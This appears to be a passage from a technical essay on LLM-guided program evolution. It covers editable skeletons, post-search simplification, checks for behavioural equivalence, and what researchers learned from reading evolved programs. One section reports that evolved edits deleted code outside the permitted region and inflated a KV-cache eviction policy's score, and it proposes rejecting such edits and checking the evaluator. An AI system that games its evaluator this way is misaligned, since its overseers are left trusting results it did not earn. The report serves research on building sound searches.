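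Romera-Paredes and colleagues think the skeleton helps because the model doesn't waste attempts rewriting known code, where one mistake can make the whole program invalid. Such mistakes were a serious problem for the small model they used in 2023. Current models rarely get a greedy loop wrong, so the performance gain may well be smaller now. With any model, the skeleton still leaves the reader less new code to read.

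A tighter skeleton can also help the search. With its original skeleton, FunSearch failed to find a full-sized admissible set for vectors of length 15. The team had noticed a symmetry in a smaller solution, so they rewrote the skeleton to consider only symmetric sets. This cut the starting list from 14.3 million vectors to 16,807 patterns, and the search then succeeded. The restriction worked because a symmetric solution existed, which nobody knew in advance.

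### Templates with free constants

In symbolic regression, people can also take the constants away from the model. Shojaee, Meidani and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-SR*, had the model write equation templates with numbered slots in place of constants. The paper calls these templates skeletons, but here the model writes them and fixed code fills them in. For an oscillator with position `x` and velocity `v`, a simple linear template would be:

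```python
def equation(x, v, params):
    return params[0] * x + params[1] * v + params[2]
```

The function's inputs stay the same throughout the search. An optimiser fits `params` to the data, and the score is the negative of the remaining error. The model tries to improve the function's structure, for instance by adding a friction term.

This division of labour greatly improves accuracy. On one oscillator problem, the full system's error was about 0.0000002, on a scale where always guessing the average gives about 1. The error was 0.378 when GPT-3.5 had to write complete equations, including the numbers. Restricting the model to one-line expressions also increased the error, but by less.

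The main benefit for a reader is that the program's structure is separate from its numbers. The model does not need to adjust constants, which is the most common type of edit in EvoTrace. The template can also cap complexity directly. In Shojaee and colleagues' benchmark runs, a template could have at most ten free constants.

Fitted constants can hide a simpler formula, though. The short oscillator formula discussed earlier contains cos(2.2528x + 1.5709), and the reader has to notice that 1.5709 is almost exactly π/2 to simplify this to −sin(2.2528x).

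Templates are less suited to decision rules like the bin-packing function. The optimisers in LLM-SR make small changes to each constant and follow the slope of the error. A small change to the 7 in `if gap <= 7` usually doesn't change any packing, so there is no slope to follow.

### Marked regions in larger files

AlphaEvolve's users mark the editable blocks with pairs of comments, and the editable region can be as small as FunSearch's or cover nearly the whole file.

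Google's heuristic for assigning jobs to machines is a case of a very small region. Let c be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that a job would use, and m the share of its free memory. The function that AlphaEvolve found is:

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

A job that would use half of the processor capacity and half of the memory gets −3. One that would use 80% of the processor capacity and 20% of the memory gets −5.25, even though c + m is the same. The function therefore favours machines with plenty of room where the job would use both resources evenly. This avoids leaving a machine with free memory but no free processor capacity.

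The surrounding scheduler, Borg, decides which machines can run the job, and the evolved function only ranks those machines. Novikov and colleagues point out that this makes the resulting decisions effectively correct by construction. An engineer who misreads the formula might misjudge its efficiency, but the formula can't send a job to a machine that can't run it.

Google's tutorial for AlphaEvolve users lets the model change much more of the program. The task is to place 26 circles in a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The model can edit both the function that places the circles and the helper that calculates how large they can be. The evaluator, including its check for overlapping circles, is fixed, so the model can't change how it is scored. But the reader has to work through the whole packing algorithm.

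Users can also choose whether the prompt includes the fixed code. Google's *AlphaEvolve API reference* recommends including it when a task needs complex reasoning about structure, but by default the prompt shows only the editable block, which saves tokens. A model that isn't shown the skeleton might unnecessarily repeat checks that the skeleton already makes.

### The seed's structure and the region's edge

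The starting code in the open region can matter as much as the region's boundaries. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) used OpenEvolve to find eviction policies, which are rules for saving memory by discarding some of the intermediate results that a language model stores for every token it reads. Each policy had one function that scored the tokens and another that kept the highest-scoring ones. The scoring function could use 17 signals that fixed code had already computed.

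The final policy is easy to read:

score = 0.55 × recent + 0.30 × nearby + 0.15 × peak

Here "recent" is the attention a token receives from the last 32 tokens, "nearby" is the average attention that the token and its neighbours receive, and "peak" is the most attention the token receives from any one group of the model's attention heads.

However, this simplicity came mostly from the people who wrote the seed. The seed already combined the same three signals, with weights of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15, and scored about 91.2 out of 100 on a long-prompt benchmark. The search only adjusted the weights, which added about 0.2 points.

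Five runs of 500 iterations, starting from a seed built on five other signals, produced no program that used any of the three, although all 17 signals were available. The team then shrank the editable block to the scoring expression and listed the three signals among its required inputs. They tried this setup in only one run, which scored 90.1 and used the "nearby" signal. Because they made both changes at once, the separate effects are unknown. The model that wrote the edits was also fairly small, so a stronger one might have used the signals without these changes.

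*Let the Barbarians In* (2025) reports that on one scheduling task, starting from a simple greedy seed led to better results than starting from a stronger published policy. The stronger policy kept the search close to its own design. On another task, a seed that was too simple made the search stall. The paper recommends starting from three to five different seeds.

#### Edits outside the markers

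Two of the runs by Poudel and colleagues suddenly jumped to 95.6, almost exactly the language model's score when it discards no tokens. An edit had deleted `[-k:]` from the end of a line in the selection function. That fragment keeps only the top k tokens, so without it the policy kept them all. After the team restored it, the two programs scored 68.2 and 27.0.

For later runs, they put the selection function outside the markers. This should have protected it, but the version of OpenEvolve they used didn't enforce the markers, and its default prompt didn't mention them. In one run of 1,500 iterations, a program that used exactly the three signals appeared at iteration 1,073 and scored 90.7. By iteration 1,264, it had been replaced as the best by a program that scored 95.6, in which an edit had again deleted `[-k:]` from the selection function.

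Someone who read only the marked block of that program would have found a plausible scoring formula and credited it with a result it did not contribute to. Poudel and colleagues propose rejecting any edit outside the markers, which takes about ten lines of code, and having the evaluator check how many tokens the policy keeps. Before relying on a skeleton, a reader should also compare the fixed code in the winning program with the original.

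### Narrow regions against whole files

Novikov and colleagues let AlphaEvolve change more of the program because complex algorithms often span several functions. They tested this on the search for faster ways to multiply matrices, where the evolved program is itself an optimiser. Averaged over three runs, AlphaEvolve did clearly better when it could change the whole program than when it could change only the loss function, which measures how far a candidate is from a correct solution.

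The winning edits suggest why. They changed the optimiser, the starting values, the training loop and the loss function, and most of those changes would have been impossible if the search could edit only the loss function. They also made the program about 150 lines longer and added 11 new settings to tune. Roughly half of the extra lines are in the loss function, so limiting edits to that function could have avoided the other half. Few people need to read this program, because they want the multiplication method it finds and can check that method directly.

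*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) also supports a wide scope. On problems about mathematical bounds, the space of programs that people let the search explore mattered far more than the search method, and expanding it improved every system tested. Widening the space helps when it had excluded the good solutions. Narrowing it also helps, as FunSearch's tighter skeleton for admissible sets did, when the good solutions are still inside. But people usually have to choose the skeleton before they know where the good solutions are.

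In the travelling salesperson problem, a narrow skeleton can exclude methods that improve a route after it is built. According to *SimpleEvol* (2026), evolved heuristics are typically the core decision function in a general framework, such as a function that picks the next city to visit while fixed code builds the route. Such a function can't improve an earlier part of the route. In Google's tutorial, the search can rewrite the function that builds the entire route, and it moves towards methods that reverse or shift sections of a finished route. These methods usually give shorter routes, but the reader has to follow a complete algorithm instead of a single decision.

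*MOTIF* (2025) makes the broader objection that evolving one heuristic in isolation overlooks components that are weak alone but strong together. *Harnessing LLMs with Direction-Scope Control for Combinatorial Solver Refinement* (2026) describes newer work on complete search algorithms and on several linked components at once.

Novikov and colleagues suggest choosing the scope by the type of solution. They expect a function that constructs the answer directly to work well for highly symmetric solutions, partly because such functions tend to be short. For irregular solutions, they find it better to evolve a search algorithm. This is a hypothesis based on their experience. If it holds, short programs are easiest to get on problems whose solutions are already highly symmetric.

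### Work for people, and clutter that stays

Writing a skeleton takes knowledge of the problem, and the first attempt may not work. Poudel and colleagues went through five versions of their setup, and the last version used none of the five signals they started with. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. They were working on the whole problem description, including the evaluator, so the skeleton was only part of that effort.

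The search can also pack complexity into a narrow open region. If the function that picks the next city has access to all the distances, it could plan the entire remaining route each time and return only the first step, without changing the skeleton. A length limit on the open region would discourage this.

Even a short function can stay obscure. One of FunSearch's functions for admissible sets has just 14 lines and builds a set of 43,596 vectors. Most of it is dense arithmetic on neighbouring entries, and it is hard to see which vectors it favours. It also sets a variable called `coeff` to 0 at the start, uses it in five places and never changes it. The last line of its loop is:

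```python
score += (1 + w)**6 * 3 * coeff**2
```

This always adds zero, but the FunSearch team missed it when they tidied their functions by hand.

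## Simplifying the winning program after the search

One FunSearch program contains a line that always adds zero. Deleting each line in turn and rerunning the evaluator would have exposed it. Deleting such lines is the most basic kind of behaviour-preserving simplification, which makes a program shorter or clearer while keeping its outputs the same, exactly or within a stated tolerance. Searches do little of this on their own, since pruning isn't prominent among the edits that lead to winning programs.

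### What has to stay the same

Before changing anything, someone has to decide what counts as the same behaviour:

| Standard | What it allows | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Identical outputs on all inputs | Renaming, and removing code that has no effect | A proof, or a run of every possible input |
| Identical outputs on the tests | Also removing code that matters only for untested inputs | Run both programs on the tests |
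| Equal score | Also making different decisions that turn out equally well | Run the evaluator |

Removing the five idle cases from the bin-packing function meets the strictest standard only if every item's size is between 20 and 100. The input range is therefore part of the standard and belongs in a comment next to the simplified code.

An equal score is a much weaker requirement. A simplified rule could put every item in a different bin from the original and still use the same number of bins. That is fine for someone who only wants a good packing, but less useful for understanding why the original worked, because the simplified program may work for a different reason.

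The comparison also needs a definition of "output". For bin packing, it should mean the chosen bin rather than the values the function returns. Otherwise, the comparison would reject valid simplifications that change those values but not the choice of bin.

### The procedure

1. Save the original, and write down the standard and the range of inputs.
2. Delete one part at a time (a statement, a branch or a term) and run the evaluator after each deletion. Restore the part if the program no longer meets the standard. Repeat until a full pass removes nothing.
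3. Ask a language model to restructure and rename what is left.
4. Compare the result with the original on many generated inputs.
5. Refit the constants, if the standard is an equal score.
6. Accept the new version if it passes, and otherwise go back to the last one that did.

The table shows a pass of step 2 through the eleven-case function, from top to bottom. When several bins tie for the highest value, the skeleton picks the first one in the list.

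| Case deleted | Effect on the values | Can the packing change? |
|---|---|---|
| `gap <= 2` | Gaps of 0 to 2 now tie with a gap of 3 | Yes |
| `gap <= 3` | A gap of 3 now ties with gaps of 4 and 5 | Yes |
| `gap <= 5` | Gaps of 4 and 5 now tie with gaps of 6 and 7 | Yes |
| `gap <= 7` | Gaps of 6 and 7 fall below an empty bin | Yes |
| `gap <= 9`, then 12, 15, 18 and 20 | Gaps of 8 to 20 change value but stay below an empty bin | No |
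| `gap <= 21` | Gaps of 8 to 21 now tie with an empty bin | Yes |

One pass removes exactly the five idle cases if the check compares packings. A check that compares only scores could easily remove more cases. For instance, without the `gap <= 3` case, the rule sometimes chooses a different bin, but it may well use the same total number of bins on 20 test instances.

The order of deletions can also matter. If someone deletes from the bottom up and checks only the score, deleting `gap <= 21` first affects only gaps of exactly 21, so the score may not change. Deleting `gap <= 20` next affects two more gap sizes, and so on, until the rule no longer avoids any awkward gaps. Comparing each version's choices with the original's, rather than the previous version's, catches the first of these steps.

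Step 2 repeats because some parts can be removed only after others. In FunSearch's 14-line function, deleting the line that sets `coeff` to 0 makes the program crash, because the variable appears in five other places. The line that always adds zero can be removed immediately. Once the remaining uses of `coeff` are replaced with 0 and simplified, its definition can be removed too.

For step 3, a model might turn the six-case function into this:

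```python
def rank(item, bins):
    """Leave at most 7 units free, or more than 21."""
    def preference(space_left):
        if space_left <= 2: return 5
        if space_left <= 3: return 4
        if space_left <= 5: return 3
        if space_left <= 7: return 2
        if space_left > 21: return 1
        return 0
    return [preference(b - item) for b in bins]
```

It's no shorter, but readers can now see which gaps the rule avoids without having to notice that 0.98 is slightly less than 0.99.

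In this case, step 4 can be a complete proof. Bins hold 150 units and the smallest item takes 20, so the gap left is a whole number from 0 to 130. That gives 8,515 pairs of different gaps. If the old and new functions rank every pair the same way, including ties, they choose the same bin from any list. A computer can check all the pairs in well under a second. Comparing the new function with the eleven-case original also requires the argument about empty bins, because the two functions rank some gaps between 8 and 20 differently.

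Refitting the constants changes the program's decisions, so it only makes sense when the simplified program just has to match the original's score. It can help after a deletion, because the remaining constants may have been compensating for the deleted part. But tuning alone often raises a program's score, as in the EvoTrace experiments, so refitting only the simplified program could hide the damage from a bad deletion. It is fairer to refit both programs and then compare them on instances that neither the search nor the clean-up has used.

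### Harmless arithmetic that moves an item

Rounding is the easiest way to break the bin-packing rule. A model simplifying the six-case function might round the scores 0.98, 0.99 and 1 all to 1. Suppose an item of size 40 would leave 15 units in a partly filled bin and 110 in an empty one. The original function scores these bins 0.98 and 0.99, so the item goes in the empty bin. After rounding, the bins tie, and the item goes in whichever comes first. If the partly filled bin comes first, it is left with 15 units that no later item can use.

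Removing a statement that does nothing on paper can also change a packing. The cluttered program in the LLM4AD demo subtracts the same amount from every bin's value, which can't change their order in exact arithmetic. It can in a computer's arithmetic. Suppose the amount is 1, and two bins have the values 0.3 and 0.1 + 0.2:

| | First bin | Second bin | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the subtraction | −0.7 | −0.7 | First |
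| Without it | 0.3 | 0.30000000000000004 | Second |

The original program subtracts 1 from both values, which moves them to a range where the numbers a computer can represent are further apart. The tiny rounding difference between the values disappears, so they tie. The tidier program omits the subtraction, so the difference remains and breaks the tie.

Say the item has size 20, and the bins have 50 and 30 units free. The original leaves 30 units free in each bin. The tidied version leaves 50 and 10, so only the tidied version can fit a next item of size 45 in an open bin. Neither choice is better in general, and the differences will probably cancel out over thousands of items. But someone who expects identical packings will see a mismatch and have to work out whether it is a bug.

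Recording the first item on which the two programs disagree, along with the values of the competing bins, helps identify the cause. If the values differ only in the sixteenth digit, the cause is rounding. A larger difference probably means the simplification changed the rule.

### Lion, from 21 statements to six

The best-documented case of this clean-up predates FunSearch. In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023), a Google team evolved an optimiser, the rule that adjusts a neural network's weights during training. They started from a standard optimiser called AdamW and made random edits, without a language model. The result, Lion, works well enough that Google used it to train a model for search advertising.

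At each training step, the program receives the gradient, which shows how the error responds to each weight. It also keeps running averages of past gradients. Chen and colleagues print the program as the search left it, an intermediate version, and the final one:

| Step | Statements left | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| Raw program | 21 | |
| Remove unused statements and rearrange | 12 | None, apart from rounding |
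| Remove a `cosh` | 11 | None |
| Remove an `arcsin` and a clipping step | 9 | Some, but no drop in quality |
| Replace three statements with a `sign` | 7 | Almost none |
| Merge two running averages, and make a constant a setting | 6 | Some |

Software did most of the first step. It recorded which statements each variable depended on, then dropped every statement that the outputs didn't depend on. Near the end of a search, this removed about 70% of a program's statements.

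The `cosh` line survived because it sets a variable that the function returns, but the next call overwrites that variable before using it. A check that looks only inside the function will miss this because it depends on how the training loop calls the function.

Removing `arcsin` and the clipping step changes the program's behaviour. Chen and colleagues justified the removal on the grounds that the score stayed the same. They reported no drop in quality but gave no figures for the comparison.

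The three statements that `sign` replaced squared a number, took the square root, and divided the original number by the result. That gives 1 for positive numbers and −1 for negative ones. The simplification is safer here because the original code divides by zero when the number is zero or so small that its square rounds to zero, as happens with 10⁻²⁵ in 32-bit arithmetic.

The merged averages are a good example of how much a small rounding can do. If g is the gradient and v is the stored average, the raw program calculates:

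m = 0.1g + 0.9v

new v = −0.109g + 1.109m

Substituting the first line into the second gives, approximately:

new v = 0.002g + 0.998v

The paper rounds 1.109 to 1.1, which turns the last line into 0.01g + 0.99v. A gradient's influence then fades by 1% per step instead of 0.2%, so the average covers roughly the last 100 steps, compared with more than 500 in the raw program. Lion is therefore closely related to the program that the search found, but not equivalent to it. The team ran their extensive tests on the published version, so this difference doesn't undermine Lion.

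They also tested how much further the simplification could go. An even simpler version keeps one running average and takes its sign, without mixing in the current gradient separately. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, for two sizes of network:

| Optimiser | Smaller network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| Lion | 79.46% | 80.77% |
| AdamW | 78.89% | 80.12% |
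| Simpler version, factor 0.9 | 78.23% | 79.54% |
| Simpler version, factor 0.99 | 78.19% | 79.90% |

Removing Lion's second constant as an extra simplification lowers the result by about a percentage point, to below AdamW's. A reader could easily mistake the constant for clutter because the two averaging steps look so alike.

A six-line program is easy for other people to modify. According to *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025), the abrupt jump in the `sign` function can prevent some models from converging, and a later variant, RLion, replaces `sign` with a smoother arctangent.

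### How often language models change behaviour

Cleaning up the Lion program required people who understood optimisers. A language model could now do much of this work, but no published study seems to report the length and score of evolved programs before and after a model cleans them up. The closest evidence comes from refactoring ordinary software.

In *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, Dristi and Dwyer (2026) asked six models to simplify or speed up short Python programs, and to return the code unchanged if they couldn't improve it safely. Of 4,368 attempts, 830 timed out or failed to compile. Of the rest, 26% behaved differently from the original on at least one input. The rate was about the same for both tasks, which is surprising because simplification usually involves smaller changes.

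These models are old or small. GPT-4o, the best of them, changed the behaviour of 9% of the programs it simplified in the easiest of the three sets and 20% in the hardest.

Current models do better on much harder tasks, but they still make mistakes. In *FrontierRefactor* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026), coding agents rewrote parts of real software to make it run faster. The code ranged from 18 to 48,000 lines, and the models included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. When the agents kept the same programming language, 86.5% of their rewrites passed every behavioural check. Across all rewrites, including translations into another language, the pass rate ranged from 57% to 80% depending on the model.

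Most failures were in unusual cases. One rewrite of code for network addresses passed 1,564 of 1,567 checks but broke some obscure rules. A typical evolved function is much shorter and has fewer special cases than this software, so the failure rate for simplifying one is probably lower than 13.5%, though unlikely to be zero.

A rewrite can also pass the checks but run slower than the original. This happened with 19.3% of all submissions in the same benchmark, even though speed was the only goal. One image parser became about 30 times slower. Someone who asks only for clearer code should therefore time the result too, especially if the evaluator has a time limit.

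In *ImprovEvolve* (2026), Kravatskiy, Khrulkov and Oseledets had a model edit finished evolved programs to improve their scores, not to simplify the code. They evolved a program that packs 11 hexagons into the smallest possible larger hexagon, then asked Gemini 3 Pro to adjust only its constants and function arguments. The side of the outer hexagon grew from 3.9245 to 3.9270, which is worse. When the model edited a program from a competing system, the result was invalid because the hexagons overlapped. After an expert edited the first program, it still reached 3.9245 and also found new best packings for 14, 17 and 23 hexagons.

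Kravatskiy and colleagues describe the model's changes as plausible-sounding but harmful. The evidence is only a handful of edits, and a newer Gemini model's edits did help on one arrangement of points on a sphere. The finding still supports running the evaluator after every change, however sensible the model's explanation is.

The wording of the request also affects the result. In *CodeTaste*, Thillen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 100 large refactorings that people had made in real projects. They scored each attempt on whether the tests still passed and how closely it matched the human version. The best agent scored 69.6% with detailed instructions, but every agent scored below 8% when the instructions named only an area to improve. The second figure may understate the quality of the agents' work, since a refactoring that differs from the human one isn't necessarily worse.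 But agents also often took shortcuts and made minimal changes unless told to plan first.

A prompt like "Clean up this function" may therefore achieve little. It is probably better to give the model a list of specific jobs, such as removing a branch that the deletion tests showed to be idle, or replacing three statements with one. The model can then do them one at a time, with a check after each.

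### What tests, fuzzing and proofs catch

Existing tests catch most changes in behaviour. In Dristi and Dwyer's experiment, the tests missed 202 of the 933 rewrites that behaved differently, or about 22%. If every correct rewrite passed its tests, about one in 14 passing rewrites was wrong.

More tests didn't help much. One set of programs had 21 tests per problem and another had three, and the tests missed about the same share in both. Dristi and Dwyer suggest that many of the extra tests exercise the same parts of the code.

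Tests inherited from the original projects can also be wrong. *Beyond Passing Tests* mentions an independent judge's review of the grading in two coding benchmarks. The judge disputed 1.4% of the results from checks written by hand for the benchmark and 32.4% of those from inherited tests.

Dristi and Dwyer found the hidden changes by differential fuzzing, which runs the old and new programs on many generated inputs and compares their outputs. They first specified what a valid input looks like, including how its parts must relate. A tool then generated 2,000 inputs for each function and 1,000 for each longer program, and a single mismatch counted as a failure. The original program supplies the expected outputs, so nobody has to know them in advance.

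Fuzzing needs many inputs to find rare differences reliably. Suppose a simplification changes the output on one input in 1,000. Twenty random tests will miss the difference 98% of the time, and 2,000 will miss it about 14% of the time. If 2,000 inputs reveal no mismatch, we can roughly conclude that the simplification affects fewer than 0.15% of such inputs.

Fuzzing can miss differences between the original and simplified programs because purely random inputs may never reach a rare branch. For bin packing, the generator should include items of exactly 20 and 100 units, bins that an item fills completely, and gaps on both sides of each threshold. Fuzzing can also flag differences on inputs that can't occur, such as items larger than a bin.

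A proof covers every input in the stated range, but often nobody can produce one. Wang, Meng and colleagues note that no method can decide for every pair of programs whether they are equivalent. But evolved functions are often simple enough for methods that work only on some programs. If the inputs are small whole numbers, a computer can try them all, as with the 8,515 pairs of gaps. If the program is a formula without branches, a computer algebra system can often show that the old formula minus the new one is zero.

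Chen and colleagues used fingerprints to recognise some equivalent programs automatically and with little computation. They built each program's fingerprint from the functions it applies and the values it applies them to. Two programs that do the same calculation with different variable names, or with extra unused lines, get the same fingerprint. A match is good evidence that two programs are equivalent, but equivalent programs can also have different fingerprints, as `sign(m)` and the three statements it replaced do.

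*SemaDiff* (2026) warns that automatically generated tests give limited assurance after a refactoring, and that checking techniques often assume basic data types and deterministic programs, assumptions that real software rarely satisfies. Small functions like `rank` usually satisfy them. Evolved programs that search at random, such as many packing algorithms, don't, so both versions have to run with the same random seed. Even then, deleting a line that draws a random number shifts every later draw. For those programs, comparing average scores over many seeds may be the only practical check.

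### A tidy story that may be false

None of these checks cover names and comments, because they don't affect how the program runs. A model can keep every output identical and still leave names or comments that mislead the reader about what the program does.

This is easy to do by accident. A model might describe the bin-packing rule as "fill a bin almost exactly, or open a new one", which is plausible and simpler than the description in the code above, but inaccurate. The rule gives an empty bin the same value as a partly filled bin that would keep more than 21 units free, so an item of size 40 can go into a partly filled bin with 70 units free, leaving 30.

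A variable can also keep its old name after its meaning has changed. The search that produced Lion started from AdamW, where `v` holds an average of squared gradients. In the evolved program, `v` holds an average of the gradients themselves, so someone who knew AdamW would have misread it. The final version correctly calls it `momentum`.

The best protection is to turn each claim into a check that a computer can run. For "leave at most 7 units free, or more than 21", the evaluator can record the space left after every placement and report any value from 8 to 21. This check finds no violations. For "or open a new one", the evaluator can look for items that went into a partly filled bin and left more than 21 units free. Such items exist, so the second claim is false.

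Deleting a part and measuring the result also tests whether a comment about that part is accurate. In *DiSciPLE*, Mall, Phoo and colleagues (2025) removed each operation from winning programs that estimate quantities such as population density from satellite images. They measured how much worse each program got and drew a diagram with thicker lines for the operations that mattered more. The diagram showed, for instance, that the density program relied heavily on highways and residential buildings. The method can miss parts that duplicate each other, since removing either one alone makes no difference.

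Lin and colleagues think a model's own explanation of what an edit did is expensive and hard to trust, so their system records which functions and constants changed and how each measurement moved. A comment in a finished program could also report a measured effect. For example, "Without this term, the rule uses 1% more bins" is easier to check than "encourages balanced packing".

Claims about the purpose of a whole program are harder to test. One way is to hide the code, give a person or a second model only the description, and ask which bin the program would choose in 50 new cases. If the description is accurate and complete, nearly all the predictions should be right. Another way is to replace every name in the code with a letter, delete the comments, and ask for a fresh description. If the two descriptions disagree, the first may have been based on the names rather than on what the code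 does.

### Cleaning up during the search

Simplification can also happen during the search, which keeps unnecessary code out of the model's prompts. The clearest example is DiSciPLE, in which a language model writes programs that return a list of features, such as how much of an image shows roads. A linear regression then weights the features and adds them up to make the prediction.

Mall and colleagues simplify every new program before it joins the population, without using a language model. Software first removes any code that the returned features don't depend on. It then drops each feature whose weight is less than 5% of the largest weight, along with any code that only that feature needed.

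They tested the system on population density with and without parts of it, adding one part at a time. Lower errors are better, and the last column is for regions far from the training data:

| Version | Error, familiar regions | Error, new regions |
|---|---|---|
| One prediction, no list of features | 0.316 | 0.484 |
| With a list of features | 0.291 | 0.426 |
| With feedback on weak areas as well | 0.287 | 0.418 |
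| With simplification as well | 0.261 | 0.381 |

**Simplification cut the error by about 9% in both kinds of region.** Mall and colleagues think it helps by removing irrelevant features that distract the model when it combines two programs. The result comes from one task and from Llama 3 8B, a small, old model. A stronger model may be better at ignoring irrelevant features and might gain less. The paper doesn't report program lengths, so it is unclear how much shorter the programs became.

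The 5% rule can delete a feature that strongly affects the prediction, because the size of a weight depends on the feature's units. Suppose one feature runs from 0 to 1 and has a weight of 1, while another runs from 0 to 1,000 and has a weight of 0.01. The second can change the prediction by up to 10, ten times as much as the first, but its weight is only 1% of the largest, so the rule deletes it. Putting all the features on the same scale first would fix this.

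Chen and colleagues deliberately left redundant statements in their programs during the search. Each random edit could change only one statement, so an unused line could be the first half of a useful change. Language models have less need for redundant statements. The software for the Lion search still skipped these statements when it ran a program. It also used fingerprints to identify equivalent programs it had already tested and reuse their scores. About 89% of new programs matched an earlier one, which reduced the computation needed for the search roughly tenfold.

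An LLM-guided search could use this arrangement by storing the full program and giving the model a cleaned copy. This would reduce the clutter in the model's input while keeping any code that might become useful later.

Thorough cleaning is too slow to do for every candidate. Testing each deletion in a 30-statement program takes 30 evaluations per pass. At five minutes per evaluation, one pass takes two and a half hours, or about 1,000 hours for a search with 400 candidates. Asking a model to rewrite every candidate would roughly double the number of model calls, and each rewrite could introduce a bug. Removing code that the output doesn't depend on takes almost no time and is very unlikely to break anything.

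Suggesting that the model simplify the program takes even less work, but may have little effect. Lin and colleagues print two prompts from their searches, and both advise the model to consider simplifying because the program is longer than 500 characters. The programs have 58 and 84 lines, well over that length, so the advice probably appears in nearly every prompt and becomes easy to ignore.

It makes sense to remove unused code automatically throughout the search and to leave deletion tests, restructuring and renaming for the end, when only one program needs the work and a person has time to read the result.

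## What people have learned by reading evolved programs

People tidy a program so that others can learn from it. A reader can learn what steps it follows, how it will behave on new inputs, and why it succeeds. For example, someone reading the bin-packing function with eleven cases can work out by hand where an item of size 40 goes. They can also predict that the function will never leave 15 units free in a bin, and explain that this helps because no item is small enough to use that space.

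### Models of how people and animals learn

The richest examples come from psychology and neuroscience. In a bandit task, a person or animal repeatedly chooses between a few options whose rewards change over time. Researchers write short programs that express their theories of how past rewards shape the next choice, and can compare the programs' predictions with real choices.

In *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) adapted FunSearch to write programs that model the behavior of humans, rats and fruit flies. For each species, the evolved programs beat the best existing models. In an early report on rats alone, *Automated Discovery of Interpretable Cognitive Programs underlying Reward-guided behavior*, Castro Rivadeneira, Stachenfeld and colleagues (2025) found that a simple neural network predicted choices significantly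 better than the programs. In a conference abstract with the same title, Castro (2025) wrote that some programs were "hard to parse" while others gave "intriguing insights".

*AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* (Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues, 2026) added simplicity as a goal. Its system, DataDIVER, runs AlphaEvolve twice. The first search maximises fit, measured as normalised likelihood. The second starts from the first one's Pareto front, rejects any program whose fit drops below a minimum, and selects for low Halstead complexity, the same family of measures that Wang and colleagues used for rock-paper-scissors.

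The three floors are set 50%, 75% and 90% of the way from the handcrafted model's fit to that of the best evolved program. If those two scored 0.40 and 0.46, the floors would be 0.43, 0.445 and 0.454. Finally, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrites each simplified program with better names and comments. Software accepts the rewrite only if its outputs match the original's in 100 short random simulations. The rewrites of 41 of the 43 programs passed.

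The table shows how the best-fitting programs did on subjects that the search never used, in percentage points of likelihood:

| Task | Compared with the handcrafted model | Compared with a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| People, four options | +5.8 | −0.9 |
| Rats, two options | +0.50 | No significant difference |
| Flies, two odours | +0.51 | +0.14 |
| Monkeys, three images | +0.47 | +1.0 |
| Rats, two-step task | +1.4 | +0.17 |

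The monkey result makes the programs look better than they are, because the network did worse there than even the handcrafted model, probably for lack of data. Overall, the programs and the networks performed about equally well.

These programs were also far more complex than the handcrafted models. On average, they had 12.7 times the Halstead effort, 2.7 times as many lines and 3.2 times as many internal variables. They had comments and sensible variable names, but Kasenberg and colleagues found them overwhelmingly long and highly repetitive. The simplified ones read quite differently:

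| Program | Halstead effort | How the team found it to read |
|---|---|---|
| Best fit | 100% | Hard to interpret |
| 90% floor | 30% | Often not fully understandable |
| 75% floor | 14% | Fully understandable with moderate effort |
| 50% floor | 10% | Readily understandable |

The printed example from the lowest floor fits on one page. Programs at that floor averaged 59% of the handcrafted models' effort. All these figures are averages of ratios, so multiplying them together doesn't give exact results. Of the 58 programs from both searches, 54 still predicted choices significantly better than the handcrafted models.

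### What the readers found

In the human task, people choose between four keys and earn between 1 and 100 points. In the standard theory, they keep an estimated value for each key and move it part of the way toward each new reward from that key. If a key's estimated value is 40 and the key gives 80 points, the new estimate might be 52.

The evolved programs seemed to do the same. Kasenberg and colleagues then had software delete or replace each operation in turn, and found they could simplify the update to plain overwriting, which makes the new value 80. Nobody had noticed this on a first reading. The values of the other three keys drift toward the person's recent average reward.

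Together, these two rules predict that the latest reward from a key encourages people to stay with it, while older rewards encourage them to leave it. Suppose someone presses key A three times and earns 90, 50 and 50. A is now worth 50 whatever the first reward was, but the 90 raised the recent average, so the other keys look better than they would if the first reward had also been 50. The team looked for this odd pattern in the human data and found it, but the handcrafted model doesn't produce it.

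People tend to repeat a choice out of habit, but in two of the programs this habit could drop to zero after a single different choice. In standard models, a longer run of one choice always makes a return to it more likely, but in the data the chance of returning rose for runs of up to about five choices and then fell.

Earlier models of monkey behavior added a novelty bonus to a new image's expected reward, so the bonus had to fade at the same rate as any other expectation. Eight of nine evolved programs tracked novelty separately from expected reward, which corrected the earlier models' tendency to underestimate how strongly monkeys initially prefer new images.

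In all three cases, someone read a program, worked out what it implied and checked the implication. This is good evidence that they could predict the program's behaviour, but weaker evidence about brains, because the checks used existing data from the same experiments that the search had fitted. A program that fits well should reproduce patterns in that data, including ones nobody has looked for. Kasenberg and colleagues treat the programs as candidate hypotheses and say the real test is a very different kind of experiment.

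### With and without a simplicity objective

Comparing the 2025 programs with DataDIVER's doesn't isolate the effect of selecting for simplicity. Only DataDIVER selected for it, but DataDIVER also replaced FunSearch with AlphaEvolve, a stronger search, which by itself may well lead to longer programs. (FunSearch's own preference for short programs would hardly matter here, because it applies only when programs tie, and likelihoods rarely do.) The two papers do share three species, the same basic form of program and the practice of holding out half the subjects. Castro and colleagues also describe their programs as readily interpretable, so the papers don't clearly disagree about legibility.

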